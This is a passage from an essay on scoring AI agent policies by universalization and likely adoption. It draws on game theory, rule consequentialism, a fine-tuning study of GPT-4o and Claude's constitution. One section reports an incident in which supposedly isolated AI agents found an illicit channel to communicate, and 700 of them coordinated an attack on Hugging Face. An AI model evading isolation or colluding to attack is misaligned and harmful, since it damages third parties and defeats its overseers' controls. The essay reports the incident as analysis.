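- cooperate: (1 − κ) · 0 + κ · 3 = 3κ
- defect: (1 − κ) · 1 + κ · 1 = 1

so the agent cooperates if κ is above 1/3. If the other player is certain to cooperate, they are worth

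- cooperate: (1 − κ) · 3 + κ · 3 = 3
- defect: (1 − κ) · 5 + κ · 1 = 5 − 4κ

and the agent cooperates only if κ is above 1/2.

At κ = 0.4 the agent therefore cooperates with a defector (1.2 versus 1) and defects on a cooperator (3.4 versus 3), which is close to the opposite of what most people would want. The imagined benefit of cooperating is 2κ in both cases, because mutual cooperation is worth 2 points more than mutual defection. But by cooperating the agent loses 1 real point against a defector and 2 against a cooperator. A κ of 0.4 is high enough to outweigh the smaller loss but not the larger.

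If the agent expects a fraction q of the others to cooperate, then with κ = 0.4 it cooperates as long as q is below one third. A population made up entirely of such agents would settle with a third of them cooperating and an average payoff of about 1.9.

These thresholds assume that the agent must pick one action. If it can randomize, its best reply at κ = 0.4 to an opponent who is certain to defect is to cooperate 75% of the time. Alger and Weibull note that this is because the imagined term depends on the square of the agent's own probabilities.

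Other payoffs reverse the pattern. In the game from Hill, Brown and Paarporn, an agent gives up 19 points by cooperating with a defector and only 1 by cooperating with a cooperator, and the thresholds are 0.95 and 0.5. An agent with κ = 0.7 would cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. In a mixed population it would start cooperating only when about 93% of the others did, close to the 94% at which cooperation breaks even. So partial universalization does well in this game and badly in the other one. Intermediate values of κ produce the perverse behaviour if defecting gains more against a cooperator (T − R, in the earlier notation) than against another defector (P − S), but not if it gains less.

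### From a moral preference to an impact penalty

A designer would turn the formula into a penalty by replacing the payoff with task reward minus λ times harm. The harm has to be included explicitly because homo moralis universalizes her own payoff, and Fosgerau and Weibull point out that a harm she does not experience herself plays no part in her moral reasoning. Two factories with κ = 1 could keep poisoning a river used only by a town downstream, since neither would be worse off if both did it.

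In a large population where a share a already follows the policy, imagining that a fraction κ of the rest switch gives an imagined share of

a + κ(1 − a)

and the penalty is λ times the height of the harm curve there. If nobody follows the policy yet, the imagined share is simply κ. The score is then a fixed-rate test, with κ in place of Hooker's 90%, and it has the same trouble with sudden jumps. Suppose a policy does no harm until 50 agents out of 100 follow it, and none of the others follows it now. At κ = 0.4, the imagined number of followers reaches 50 with a probability of under 4%, so the penalty almost vanishes. At κ = 0.6 the probability is over 98%.

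The penalty works differently in small groups. In the earlier lake example, the fifth boat could take 42 tons a month while the other four took 2 each, as long as no second boat did the same. Even at κ = 0.1, the chance that at least one of the four switches in the thought experiment is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. The fifth boat would therefore be charged about a third of the penalty for emptying the lake, even if the other four were certain to stay at 2 tons.

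A designer might think it simpler to compute the harm at the present share and the harm at full adoption, and average the two with weights 1 − κ and κ. Fosgerau and Weibull show that this is the same thing only if harm is linear in what others do. The three invented policies from the previous section show how far apart the two can be when nobody has adopted any of them and κ is 0.4:

| | A: 8(1 − a) | B: 3 | C: 1 + 11a² | Least harm |
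|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm at an imagined share of 40% | 4.8 | 3 | 2.76 | C |
| 60% of harm at no adoption plus 40% of harm at full adoption | 4.8 | 3 | 5.4 | B |

The imagined share never exceeds 40% here, so the first score doesn't reflect how bad C becomes when it is common. The weighted average does, but it depends only on the two ends of the curve.

### Why evolution might favour a particular κ

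Nothing so far determines what κ should be. Alger and Weibull derived the formula from a model of which preferences survive, rather than choosing it for its moral appeal. In the model, members of a large population meet in pairs, nobody can see anyone else's preferences, and types that earn higher payoffs spread. The pairing can be assortative, meaning that members of the same type meet more often than they would by chance. An index σ measures this as the probability that a resident meets a resident minus the probability that a newcomer meets a resident, when newcomers are very rare. At σ = 0 pairing is random, and at σ = 1 each type meets only itself.

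Alger and Weibull prove that the stable degree of morality equals σ, as long as each strategy has a unique best reply. The reasoning is short. Rare newcomers who play x among residents who play y meet their own kind with probability σ, so on average they earn

(1 − σ) · π(x, y) + σ · π(x, x)

which is the homo moralis formula with κ = σ. Residents who already maximize this expression leave newcomers nothing better to do, and the newcomers can at best match them. If σ is 0.4 in the prisoner's dilemma above, a few cooperators among defectors earn 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 on average, more than the 1 point of the residents, and so they spread.

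The result depends heavily on its conditions. With random pairing, it gives κ = 0, which is plain self-interest. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) infers that if markets match people less assortatively, people should show less of this morality in market dealings than among business partners or co-authors. *Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists*, a reply to Alger and Weibull, gives a counterexample to their theorem and repairs the theorem. It also shows that the theorem fails if players can settle into equilibria in which they randomize or take different roles. If they can randomize, any stable preference behaves like ordinary altruism, with a weight of σ on the other player's payoff. This altruism is closer to an ordinary impact penalty, so the evolutionary argument no longer favours universalizing under those conditions.

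The theorem also takes the matching process as given. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) lets agents choose whom to deal with and finds that stable outcomes match agents only with others of the same label. "Morally constrained selfish types" can then be at a disadvantage in a broad class of games.

Matching among AI agents could be highly assortative or nearly random, depending on who buys them. If one supplier's robots fill a whole warehouse, they meet only one another and σ is close to 1. If every warehouse has one robot from each supplier, σ is about 0. Operators who keep whichever agents earn most would favour a high κ in the first case and no universalization in the second. But the theorem is about which κ survives, and a designer wants to know which κ limits harm. In a randomly mixed population playing the prisoner's dilemma above, selection leads to κ = 0 and everyone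 earns 1 point instead of 3.

### Taxes and emissions caps

Fosgerau and Weibull apply homo moralis to shoppers, which comes closer to an impact penalty because the harm is a side effect that everybody shares. Each of n consumers decides whether to buy one unit of a good. A unit causes an environmental cost z, spread equally over the whole population, so a selfish buyer bears only z/n of the harm and in a large population barely notices it. A buyer with degree of morality κ imagines others following her buying rule too. In a large population, she buys if

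value to her − price > κ · (environmental cost she expects)

If the cost is 10 and κ is 0.3, she buys only when her surplus is above 3. She doesn't need to know what anyone else is doing, because the cost adds up linearly.

That rule applies to buyers who don't know that the government returns environmental tax revenue to the public. Economists normally recommend a tax equal to the full environmental cost, here 10. If these buyers all have the same κ and know the environmental cost, the best tax is (1 − κ)z, or 7, because their moral concern has the same effect as a tax of 3. Buyers who do know about the refund subtract the tax from the cost in their moral reasoning. The best tax for them is 10, because the refund to the public then exactly offsets the damage, so a purchase does no net harm to others and even very moral buyers behave as if they were selfish.

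The same double counting could happen inside an AI agent. If a shopping agent has a fixed internal penalty of 3 and also pays a tax of 10, it treats a harm of 10 as if it were 13 and skips worthwhile purchases. If the penalty worked like an informed moral buyer, it would count only harm that the agent's owner has not already paid for. Fosgerau and Weibull prove that when both kinds of buyer share a market, no single tax is right for everyone. The best compromise lies between 7 and 10, and at that tax informed buyers buy too much while uninformed buyers buy too little.

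In their model, extra restraint by some uninformed buyers only partly makes up for its absence in others, provided that demand falls less and less steeply as the price rises. A population in which κ varies then buys more and does more damage than one in which everyone has the average κ. For example, suppose demand falls exponentially, the average value of the good to buyers is 10, the harm is 10 and there is no tax. If half the buyers have κ = 0.6 and the other half have κ = 0, they buy about 5% more in total than if all had κ = 0.3.

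A binding cap on emissions changes the result of the thought experiment. Under a scheme such as the European Union's, producers must hold an allowance for what they emit, and the number of allowances is fixed. A buyer who understands this and imagines others buying as freely as she does will conclude that the price of allowances would rise but emissions would stay the same, so she no longer has a moral reason to hold back. Fosgerau and Weibull prove that if the cap is no higher than emissions would be under the full tax, there is an equilibrium in which all informed consumers behave selfishly, whatever their values of κ below 1. With a looser cap, a sufficiently moral buyer would still hold back, because if enough others did the same, the cap would no longer bind and emissions would fall.

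When a cap fixes the total catch, the harm curve is flat. If an authority enforced a total catch of 50 tons on the lake, a boat that left part of its quota unused would only free those tons for others. An impact penalty that scaled up the boat's own catch as if every boat fished the same way would count damage that the cap already prevents.

Fosgerau and Weibull show that when environmental damage accelerates with total pollution, a homo moralis buyer cuts back further if others pollute more, because each unit does more damage in the world she imagines. This response disappears at κ = 1, where the world she imagines no longer includes anyone else's actual behaviour. The fully universalized boats on the lake likewise stayed at 10 tons while a fifth boat took 20.

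For comparison with human beings, Fosgerau and Weibull cite laboratory estimates of κ with a mean of 0.13 and a maximum of 0.8.

### Training language models towards a chosen κ

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, tried to give a language model a particular κ. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a small set of examples. Each example was a prisoner's dilemma with its own payoffs, in which one player moves first and the other responds, followed by a worked calculation and the best strategy according to the formula. One version, the "moral" agent, was trained on 400 examples with κ = 0.5, and another, the "rational" agent, on 400 with κ = 0. Both sets used the same beliefs about the other player, taken from how often people cooperate in experiments.

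The researchers then had each model play 50 sessions of six such dilemmas, six trust games and six ultimatum games, and estimated the κ that best fitted its choices.

| | κ in training | Estimated κ | Cooperated after the first player cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral agent | 0.5 | 0.41 | 89% |
| Rational agent | 0 | 0.17 | 0% |
| GPT-4o without the training | none | 0.05 | 98% |
| People (earlier experiment) | none | 0.10 | 31% |

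Untrained GPT-4o cooperated almost regardless of the payoffs, which fits a strong dislike of earning more than the other player better than it fits universalizing. The moral agent's choices depended more on the payoffs. In one of the six dilemmas, a cooperator and a defector together earned 100 points, while two cooperators together earned 90. Players were equally likely to move first or second, so everyone would have earned more on average if they all cooperated when moving first and defected when moving second than if they all always cooperated. In that dilemma, the moral agent cooperated only 32% of the time after the other player had cooperated, compared with 100% in the other five. Simply describing the desired values in the prompt did not produce such distinctions.

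However, there are reasons to doubt that the training installed the formula itself. One is that the moral agent's beliefs changed along with its choices. The training examples set the share of second players who would return cooperation at 28%, but the agent reported expecting 80%. In five of the six dilemmas, its stated beliefs were optimistic enough to make cooperating first the selfish choice too. Those beliefs can't explain why it was also ready to return cooperation when defecting would have earned it more, so it seems to have acquired both a preference and something like the false belief that others will do as it does. On the lake, an agent with that belief would misjudge how many fish the other boats would leave.

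The behaviour also carried over poorly to games unlike the training examples. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes a split and the other accepts it or leaves both with almost nothing. According to Lu and colleagues, a Kantian player would propose an unequal split and accept any offer. Their moral agent always proposed an equal split and accepted unequal offers only 49% of the time.

In another test, pairs of agents ran two competing firms for 300 rounds. The competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.93. When the prompt emphasized long-run profit, two untrained models charged 1.84 on average, two rational agents 1.73 and two moral agents 1.64. When it emphasized undercutting, the moral agents lowered their price to 1.44, slightly below the competitive price. Lu and colleagues read this as consistent with Kantian preferences, but the formula implies higher prices, because a firm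 that universalizes its own profit wants both firms to charge more. With κ = 0.5, each would charge about 1.71 in a single round of this market. Low prices would follow only if the payoff included the customers' welfare, which it did not. The agent may instead have learned to act in ways that people associate with morality.

The researchers also asked about self-driving cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more pedestrians. The moral agent's stated willingness to buy one was about the same whether it imagined travelling with family or a co-worker (66% and 67%), whereas the rational agent's was 88% with a co-worker and 20% with family. The untrained model gave 66% and 71%, so training seems to have changed the rational agent far more than the moral one.

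GPT-4o is an old model, and later ones may be less generous. Lu and colleagues had two of OpenAI's small reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, play the original games, and cooperation fell almost to zero except in the ultimatum game. Training such models to universalize would start from near-selfish behaviour instead of indiscriminate cooperation.

Only the pricing test mixed the two trained types. With the prompt about long-run profit, the moral agent charged 1.68 and the rational agent 1.66, and the rational agent earned more. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the moral agent settling on a price and hardly changing it, which let its rival adjust to it. The test had only a few runs, and the payoff again left out the customers, who paid both firms' high prices.

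## Scoring a policy by its likely adoption

A designer who sets κ at 0.4 has the agent imagine each of the others switching to its policy with a probability of 40%, even if almost none of them will. Tobia would use the probability that they really will. He developed this test for moral codes as an alternative to Ridge's plain average, and calls it the maximizing-expectation rate. The ideal code is the one with the highest value of

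Σ p(lₙ) · E[uₙ]

for n from 0 to 100. Here p(lₙ) is the probability that n% of people will accept the code if someone implements it, and E[uₙ] is the utility to expect at that level.

The same sum over the harm curve gives an impact penalty based on what may be called the expected-adoption score:

λ · Σ P(a | π) · H(π, a)

P(a | π) is the probability that a share a will follow π once the designer has released it. These probabilities can differ between policies, since operators will adopt a policy more readily if they lose little task reward by following it.

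This score reduces to several of the earlier tests under particular forecasts. A designer who is certain of full adoption gets the universalized penalty, one who is certain of 90% adoption gets Hooker's test, and one who thinks every share equally likely gets Ridge's. Tobia makes a similar point about Smith's optimum rate test, which selects the same code as Tobia's own test if people are certain to reach the level of adoption at which the best code has its best results.

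Tobia's test can reject the code with the highest peak. He replies that he wants an ideal code for the real world, so a peak that people will probably never reach should count for little. The test can also favor a code with a small chance of an enormous benefit over one that does well at every level of adoption. Tobia accepts this because the test weights the benefit by its probability. It weights unlikely disasters the same way. Policy D, which does 100 units of harm between 19% and 21% adoption and none elsewhere, did well on every test in the earlier comparison. If there is a 5% chance that adoption falls in that range, policy D's expected harm is 5 units, so it loses to policy B, whose expected harm is 3.

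### Three policies and two possible shares

Suppose a developer whose agents make up 20% of a population is choosing among policies A, B and C from the same comparison. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that either everyone else adopts the chosen policy, perhaps because a regulator makes it compulsory, or nobody else does. Let p be the probability that everyone adopts it, and assume p is the same for all three policies.

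| | Harm at 20% adoption | Harm at total adoption | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.4 | 0 | 6.4(1 − p) |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 1.44 | 12 | 1.44 + 10.56p |

C has the lowest expected harm if p is below about 0.148, B if p is between 0.148 and 0.531, and A if p is higher. B is the best choice over more than a third of the range of p, although it is never the best policy once the share is known.

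Forecasting errors of the same size can cause quite different amounts of harm. If p is really 0.3 and the developer estimates 0.1, it chooses C and causes 4.6 units of expected harm, where B would have caused 3. If p is really 0.1 and the developer estimates 0.3, it chooses B, which causes only 0.5 units more expected harm than C. Underestimating adoption is the more harmful mistake here because C's harm rises so steeply with p.

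Misjudging the probability of adoption near a threshold changes the choice of policy but adds little harm. At p = 0.16, a developer who mistakenly chooses C over B adds about 0.13 units of expected harm. Confident errors do much more harm. If a developer is sure that nobody will follow, but the real probability of total adoption is 0.6, choosing C causes 7.8 units of expected harm, while A would cause 2.6.

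It is tempting to replace the whole forecast with its average. If p is 0.25, the average share is 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 100% = 40%. At exactly 40% adoption, C does 2.76 units of harm and beats B. But adoption in this example is never 40%. C's expected harm is 0.75 × 1.44 + 0.25 × 12 = 4.08, so B is the better choice. The reason is that C's harm depends on the square of the share, which gives

expected harm of C = 1 + 11 · (average share² + variance of the share)

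Policy A's harm is linear in the share of the population that adopts it, so a designer can score it using only the average forecast share. If a policy's harm accelerates as it spreads, or jumps at a threshold as in the warehouse corridor, the designer also needs to know how uncertain the forecast is.

### Calculating the share

Tobia's formula does not specify where the probabilities come from. Timothy Miller (2015), in *Solving Rule-Consequentialism's Acceptance Rate Problem*, proposes calculating acceptance from the way people would teach and enforce a code. He defines an expanded code as a set of moral rules plus particular methods of teaching and enforcing them. A code is ideal if it belongs to an expanded code and no other expanded code has greater value. Acceptance rates can differ between rules, so nearly everyone might accept a ban on theft while far fewer accept a duty to give to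 charity. Miller also gives compliance as much attention as acceptance.

For AI agents, the counterpart of an expanded code is a policy and a plan for distributing it. The next table uses invented figures for three such plans and adds each plan's cost, in units of harm, to the policy's harm. For simplicity, each plan leads to the same share whichever policy it distributes, though Miller's method would require a separate calculation for each policy.

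| Plan | Share | Cost | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install it in the developer's own agents only | 20% | 0 | 6.4 | 3 | 1.44 |
| Release it free to everyone | 60% | 0.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 5.46 |
| Campaign for a law that requires it | 95% | 2 | 2.4 | 5 | 12.93 |

A is the worst policy for a developer that uses it only in its own agents and the best for one that can get a law passed requiring it. A developer comparing all nine combinations would install C in its own agents and not share it.

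Tobia, in *Rule-Consequentialism's Assumptions* (2018), argues that calculated rates only move the problem, because a method of teaching does not guarantee a particular rate of acceptance. In the table above, a free release might lead to 60% adoption every time, or it might lead to 20% half the time and 100% otherwise. C's harm before costs is 4.96 in the first situation and averages 6.72 in the second. Whoever fills in the table must therefore first decide whether to use the best case, a plain average or a weighted one, and calculated rates were supposed to make that decision unnecessary.

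Tobia adds that nobody can simply stipulate the method either. Political processes and social norms affect what schools and courts end up doing, so an attempt to teach a code in one way may turn into something slightly different. He illustrates this with four codes and gives the value of each under four methods of teaching, which have probabilities of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%. His figures lead to these results for each code:

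| | Plain average | Average weighted by probability | Best result | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code 1 | 5 | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| Code 2 | 4 | 2.8 | 10 | 2 |
| Code 3 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 8 | 2 |
| Code 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Higher values are better, and a different code scores best in each column. Code 4 scores best only under a rule that ranks codes by their worst result, which Tobia calls maximin. All the familiar disagreements about acceptance also arise about teaching.

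The same questions arise for other assumptions, such as how closely the future will resemble the present. A developer's forecast of adoption might be accurate for this year's market but useless after a new competitor enters. Tobia thinks the probability-weighted average is the only approach that seems plausible for all of these questions.

His objection refutes the claim that calculated rates make a forecast unnecessary, but the method can still be used to produce one. A developer can estimate the probable shares for each policy and plan, then use those probabilities in the expected-adoption score.

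In his reply, *From Compliance, to Acceptance, to Teaching* (2020), Miller argues for evaluating the teaching of a code and treating its acceptance as one of the consequences. He offers no better criterion for choosing under uncertainty. He thinks the search for one has distracted rule consequentialists from deciding where in the theory the assumptions belong, and he doubts that a single criterion fits every such choice. Dale Miller, in *Moral Education and Rule Consequentialism* (2020), also finds the acceptance rates of Hooker, Ridge and Smith unsatisfactory. *Acceptance-based or teaching-based rule consequentialism* (2024) concludes instead that versions of rule consequentialism based on teaching are no better than those based on acceptance.

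Whatever the answer in ethics, the teaching version describes a developer's position more accurately. A developer decides how to train and release its agents. How many others follow the policy depends on that decision and on many made by other people.

### What a developer can know

A developer knows roughly how many agents it runs and what it trained them to do. It knows much less about rivals, whose policies may be secret and may change with the next model. Its evidence about people is mostly indirect, such as the experiments in which Americans exploited a cooperative machine more readily than Japanese participants did. The share of actors who follow the policy can also change after release, as it does in Ao and Wu's model, where demand for constrained AI gradually disappears.

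Even the developer's own share is uncertain, because installing a policy does not guarantee that every instance will follow it. If all developers install A but only 60% of instances comply, A does 3.2 units of harm, slightly more than B, so a forecast of universal installation isn't enough to justify A. At 20% installation and the same rate of compliance, the share that follows A is 12%, and A does about 7 units of harm.

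An incident in July 2026 shows how differently agents from one developer can behave. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found an illicit way to communicate, and that 700 of them worked together on the attack. METR's report quotes one agent that judged the activity malicious and decided not to take part.

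Cotra mentions that several models were involved, so part of the split may come from differences between models rather than from identical copies behaving differently. The other 500 agents had also used the illicit channel, so they weren't necessarily complying with the rules. But a developer that had forecast either universal compliance or universal defection would have been badly wrong about which agents joined the attack.

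Contact between the agents also matters. If 1,200 agents decided independently, each with a 58% chance of joining, repeats of the incident would almost always involve between 650 and 750 attackers. If the agents persuaded or imitated one another, the number could vary much more from one repeat to the next, and the average would not show that variation.

That difference can decide whether to choose a policy such as C. Imagine that one company supplies every agent in a large population and each instance has a 50% chance of following its policy. If the instances vary independently, about half will follow it, and C does 3.75 units of harm. If they all follow it or all don't, C does 12 units half the time and 1 unit otherwise, an average of 6.5. A averages 4 units in both cases, so C is better than A if the instances vary independently but much worse if they vary together. A developer could estimate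 how much instances vary together by running many copies in the same simulation, with and without contact between them, and recording how much the share that follows the policy changes from run to run.

### How Claude's constitution treats a reply

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its model Claude to behave, applies related reasoning to individual conversations. Many people send Claude the same message for different reasons, so Anthropic considers Claude's decisions about how to respond "more like policies than individual choices". It suggests imagining 1,000 users sending the message and choosing the best reply given everyone who might plausibly have sent it.

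Anthropic's example is a question about which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed. Most of the people asking are probably curious or want to stay safe, and the information is easy to find, so Claude can tell them what not to combine. For some tasks, Claude should refuse even if only one user in a million is dangerous.

Like the expected-adoption score, the exercise weights each kind of user by how common it is. It also assumes that every instance of Claude would answer the message in the same way, which is full adoption within one developer's fleet. Outside the fleet, Anthropic largely takes existing conditions as given. A harm weighs less if Claude's help makes little difference, for example because the information is freely available. Claude doesn't need to act as the last line of defence against misuse, because Anthropic and the companies that build products on Claude can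 have their own safeguards.

Other passages are about effects that accumulate across conversations. Anthropic worries that if Claude nudged people towards its own views, the effect on society could be far greater than if one person did so. It also says Claude is in "an unusually repeated game", where a lie that seems justified in one conversation can damage trust in later ones. It notes that illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally needed many soldiers, officials and citizens to cooperate, and wants Claude to see itself as one, or perhaps many, of those who can refuse.

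That last case also depends on adoption outside the fleet. If a rival's system will do the work, Claude's refusal may not prevent it. Anthropic still wants Claude to refuse, and some of its rules are explicitly meant to hold whatever others do. For example, Claude should never undermine human oversight of AI, even to prevent somebody else's attack with biological weapons. Anthropic accepts worse outcomes in such cases in return for predictable behaviour. A developer using the expected-adoption score would have to treat undermining oversight as an enormous harm to get the same result, and a sufficiently alarming forecast could still outweigh that harm.

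Anthropic also notes that it can see patterns across many interactions that a single conversation may not reveal. This is a good reason for a developer to forecast adoption when it trains the policy, rather than leave each instance to estimate it.

### When every developer makes the same forecast

Suppose five developers each supply 20% of the agents in a population. Each predicts that the other four will not use C, and installs it because C does only 1.44 units of harm at 20% adoption. Adoption then reaches 100%, and the harm is 12 units. All five followed the method correctly, but their forecasts were wrong because all five acted on them. The same happens on the lake if each of five boats sees the others taking 2 tons a month and decides that it can safely take 42.

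This is the most serious objection to scoring a policy by its likely adoption. Better data on past behaviour would not have helped, because the others had left C alone until then. The forecast has to include the chance that others see the same data, use the same score and reach the same conclusion.

Call that chance q. If the other four developers will either all make the same choice or all do something else, q replaces p in the earlier calculation. A developer should then choose C over B only if it is more than 85% confident that the others won't reason as it does. If each of the four independently has a probability q of making the same choice, C is acceptable up to about q = 0.24. The limit is higher because all five are less likely to choose C together.

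If every developer is certain to reason alike, q is 1 and the expected-adoption score becomes the universalized penalty. All five developers choose A, everybody follows it, and the harm is zero, as predicted. So an accurate forecast can itself justify assuming full adoption, provided the whole population is made up of agents whose developers reason this way.

In a mixed population it does not. Suppose the developers who use this method supply 60% of the agents, and the rest are people and systems that ignore the policy. If those developers all reason alike, they should expect 60% adoption. At that level, B does 3 units of harm, A does 3.2 and C does 4.96.

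Five developers who share a forecast and a scoring rule will tend to choose the same policy, even if none of them causes the others to do so. Including q accounts for this correlation, so it is not a form of the magical thinking described earlier. Unlike κ, q can also be corrected by evidence. A developer that finds its rivals using different methods should lower q.

Sharing one forecast of adoption, the obvious practical remedy, can make matters worse. A critic might object that Tobia's test demands far too much knowledge and computation. Tobia answers that expected values are meant for cases where knowledge is missing, and that people can communicate and divide up the work of finding the ideal code. AI developers could do this by paying one forecaster to estimate adoption for all of them, but they would then all rely on the same number, which raises q.

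A shared forecast for C may be impossible to get right. Suppose the developers are choosing only between B and C, and the forecaster publishes the share expected to choose C. C does less harm than B below about 43% adoption and more above it. A forecast below that level therefore leads everyone to choose C, and a forecast above it leads everyone to choose B, so both turn out wrong. Only a forecast of about 43% can come true, because the developers are then indifferent and might happen to split in that proportion. At that share, C does 3 units of harm, the same as B, so it has no advantage.

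The danger with A is that a forecast of its adoption can confirm itself. Suppose the choice is between A and B, where A is better above 62.5% adoption. If the forecaster predicts that few will adopt A, everyone chooses B and the prediction looks accurate, but the harm is 3 units when it could have been zero if everyone had adopted A. If the forecaster predicts that everyone will adopt A, and everyone believes it, that prediction also comes true. A trusted forecaster could therefore bring about the better outcome by announcing it. But if only half the population acts on the announcement, A does 4 units of harm and B would have been safer.

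### Guarding against full and likely adoption together

A designer who does not trust the forecast could check a policy at two shares and use the worse result. If â is the likely share, the penalty is

λ · max{H(π, 1), H(π, â)}

With a likely share of 20%, A scores 6.4 because it does badly when few follow it, and C scores 12 because it does badly when everyone follows it. B scores 3, so the designer chooses B. If all five developers make this calculation, together they cause 3 units of harm instead of the 12 they would have caused with C.

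This combined score also corrects some errors of the universalized penalty. When one boat on the lake is likely to take 20 tons a month, the score favours 7.5 tons each for the other four boats instead of 10. In Boat, it favours the rule to keep throwing lifejackets over the rule to throw only one.

The cautious choice, B, is not the best policy at either level of adoption. If adoption stays at 20%, B does 1.56 units more harm than C, and if adoption is total, it does 3 units more than A. The designer accepts the certainty of a moderate harm to rule out a large one. The score also keeps most of the needless restraint, since it still limits the fifth boat to 10 tons when the others take only 2 each.

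Taking the larger of two harms creates a different problem when one of them is already unavoidable. Suppose three boats are forecast to take 20 tons each, which would destroy the lake even if the other two stayed in port. The harm at the likely share is then total whatever those two do, so their penalty is the same for taking 10 tons as for taking everything. Only the task reward differs, so they take everything. If the forecast was wrong and the three boats would have cut back, the two have destroyed a lake that could have survived.

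Both problems become smaller if the designer compares full adoption with the whole forecast instead of a single likely share:

λ · max{H(π, 1), Σ P(a | π) · H(π, a)}

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the three heavy users of the lake will cut back to 2 tons each. If the other two keep to 10 tons, the expected harm is 90% of the harm of losing the lake. If the other two take everything, it is 100%, so they have some reason to hold back.

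For A, B and C, the revised scores are 6.4(1 − p), 3 and 12. The designer chooses B if p is below 0.531 and A if it is above. These choices match those under the expected-adoption score, except that C is never allowed. Excluding C raises expected harm only when p is below 0.148, and by at most 1.56 units. At p = 0.1, it raises expected harm by about 0.5 units but removes a one-in-ten chance of 12 units of harm.

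Tobia mentions a similar rule for moral codes, "Anomaly Avoidance", which excludes any code that might turn out unusually badly and then picks the one with the highest expected value among the rest. To apply it, the designer must define "unusually badly". A limit of 10 units excludes only C and gives the same result as the revised score. A limit of 5 also excludes A as long as 20% adoption is possible, so the designer must choose B even if total adoption is 95% likely. In that case A's expected harm would be only 0.32, so the stricter limit adds nearly 2.7 units of expected harm.

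## Policies that respond to what others do

All the scores so far require the designer to choose or forecast an adoption share before releasing the policy. With a conditional policy, the designer can leave part of that judgement to the agents. The instructions depend on what others are doing, so agents can adjust to the level of compliance they find, and the designer can still ask what would happen if everyone followed the policy. On the lake, a boat might take 10 tons if the others do, and otherwise take whatever amount keeps the stock stable.

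### A procedure for the lake

Each month, a boat that follows this policy would do the following:

1. Observe the stock, S.
2. Estimate k, the number of boats that follow the policy, and n, the total catch of the boats that don't.
3. If n is no more than S/2, take (S/2 − n)/k tons.
4. If n is more than S/2, stop holding back, because restraint can no longer keep the stock level.

The formula works because whatever the boats leave in the lake doubles. If they take half the stock, the other half grows back to S. With 100 tons in the lake, the formula gives 10 tons each when all five boats follow the policy, 7.5 each for the other four when one boat takes 20, and 42 for a lone follower when the other four take 2 each. The policy therefore corrects two errors of the universalized score, doing too little and holding back needlessly.

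The formula stops a damaged lake from getting worse but doesn't repair it. At 80 tons, the boats would share 40 tons a month indefinitely. If they took only 30 tons in one month, the remaining 50 would double to 100, and they could then share 50 tons every month. Replacing S/2 with S − 50 in steps 3 and 4 would repair the lake this way whenever it holds more than 50 tons.

Giving up as soon as step 4 applies may be too hasty. Suppose three boats take 20 tons each and the other two follow the policy. If the two give up at once, they split the remaining 40 tons and no fish are left. If they instead take nothing for one month, the stock recovers to 80 tons. If the three then take 20 tons each again, the two can still split the last 20 tons, so each gets 10 tons less than by giving up at once. If the three cut back in the meantime, the fish stock survives.

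The procedure depends on knowing what the other boats take, and they may hide it. A follower can try to work it out from the stock. If the stock falls from 100 tons to 80, the follower can tell afterward that the boats overfished and that the total catch was 60, but not which boat took the extra 10. When the total is below 50, the lake refills to 100 regardless, so the follower can't tell from the stock alone whether it could safely take more, or how much.

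The philosopher Richard Brandt had a similar worry about people. He rejected rules that excuse a person from contributing when enough others already do, because people would find it too easy to believe that enough did. Smith replies that it is sometimes perfectly clear that one more contribution would achieve nothing. Whoever runs the fifth boat would need reliable reports of the other catches to know this.

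Late information also forces larger cuts. If one boat takes 20 tons a month and the other four learn about each catch two months later, they can't respond until month three, and by then they have to stop fishing altogether to save the lake.

Other boats may also learn to take first. The four followers keep the stock at 100 as long as the fifth boat catches no more than 50 tons. If it takes 49 tons, they cut back to a quarter of a ton each, and it can do the same every month. This example is invented, but it shows how a policy meant to protect the lake could leave almost the whole sustainable catch to the most aggressive boat. The followers can't respond by refusing to deal with that boat, because they can't keep it off the lake.

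### Instructions that full adoption never tests

Scoring the lake policy only at full adoption never tests its second half, so "take 10 if the others do, otherwise empty the lake" would score just as well. Parfit's conditional principles have the same weakness, as the example of the pacifist showed. Adding conditions helps only if the designer tests the policy in populations where the conditions affect behavior. The combined score from the previous section does this, because it includes the harm at likely levels of adoption.

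Conditional policies do much better on Parfit's stricter test, which requires rules to be best at every level of acceptance. None of the invented policies A, B and C passes it alone, but a designer can combine them by telling agents to follow C when adoption is below about 43%, B when it is between 43% and 62.5%, and A when it is higher. At each level of adoption, the combination does as little harm as the best of the three. Its harm averages about 1.9 units across all levels, compared with 3 for B, the single policy with the lowest average.

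This result assumes that agents know the adoption share and that outsiders react to what followers are currently doing, not to the announcement of the whole policy. If adoption is 20% but followers believe it is 70%, they follow A and the harm is 6.4 units instead of 1.44.

Conditions also have drawbacks. Hooker and Fletcher imagine a code with separate instructions for 100% acceptance, 99%, 98% and so on. People would find it very hard to learn, and Ridge accepts that a code with a few broad categories, such as "most people accept the rules", might be better. An AI agent could easily store a hundred instructions, but a developer would have to train and test the agent on each one. The agent would probably get the least practice with the levels of adoption that the developer thought least likely.

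Hooker's own code relies on one very general condition, that people should prevent disasters even if they must break other rules to do so. Hooker and Fletcher add that when every option is a disaster, people should prevent the bigger one. A person's duty ends once their sacrifices over a lifetime add up to a significant amount.

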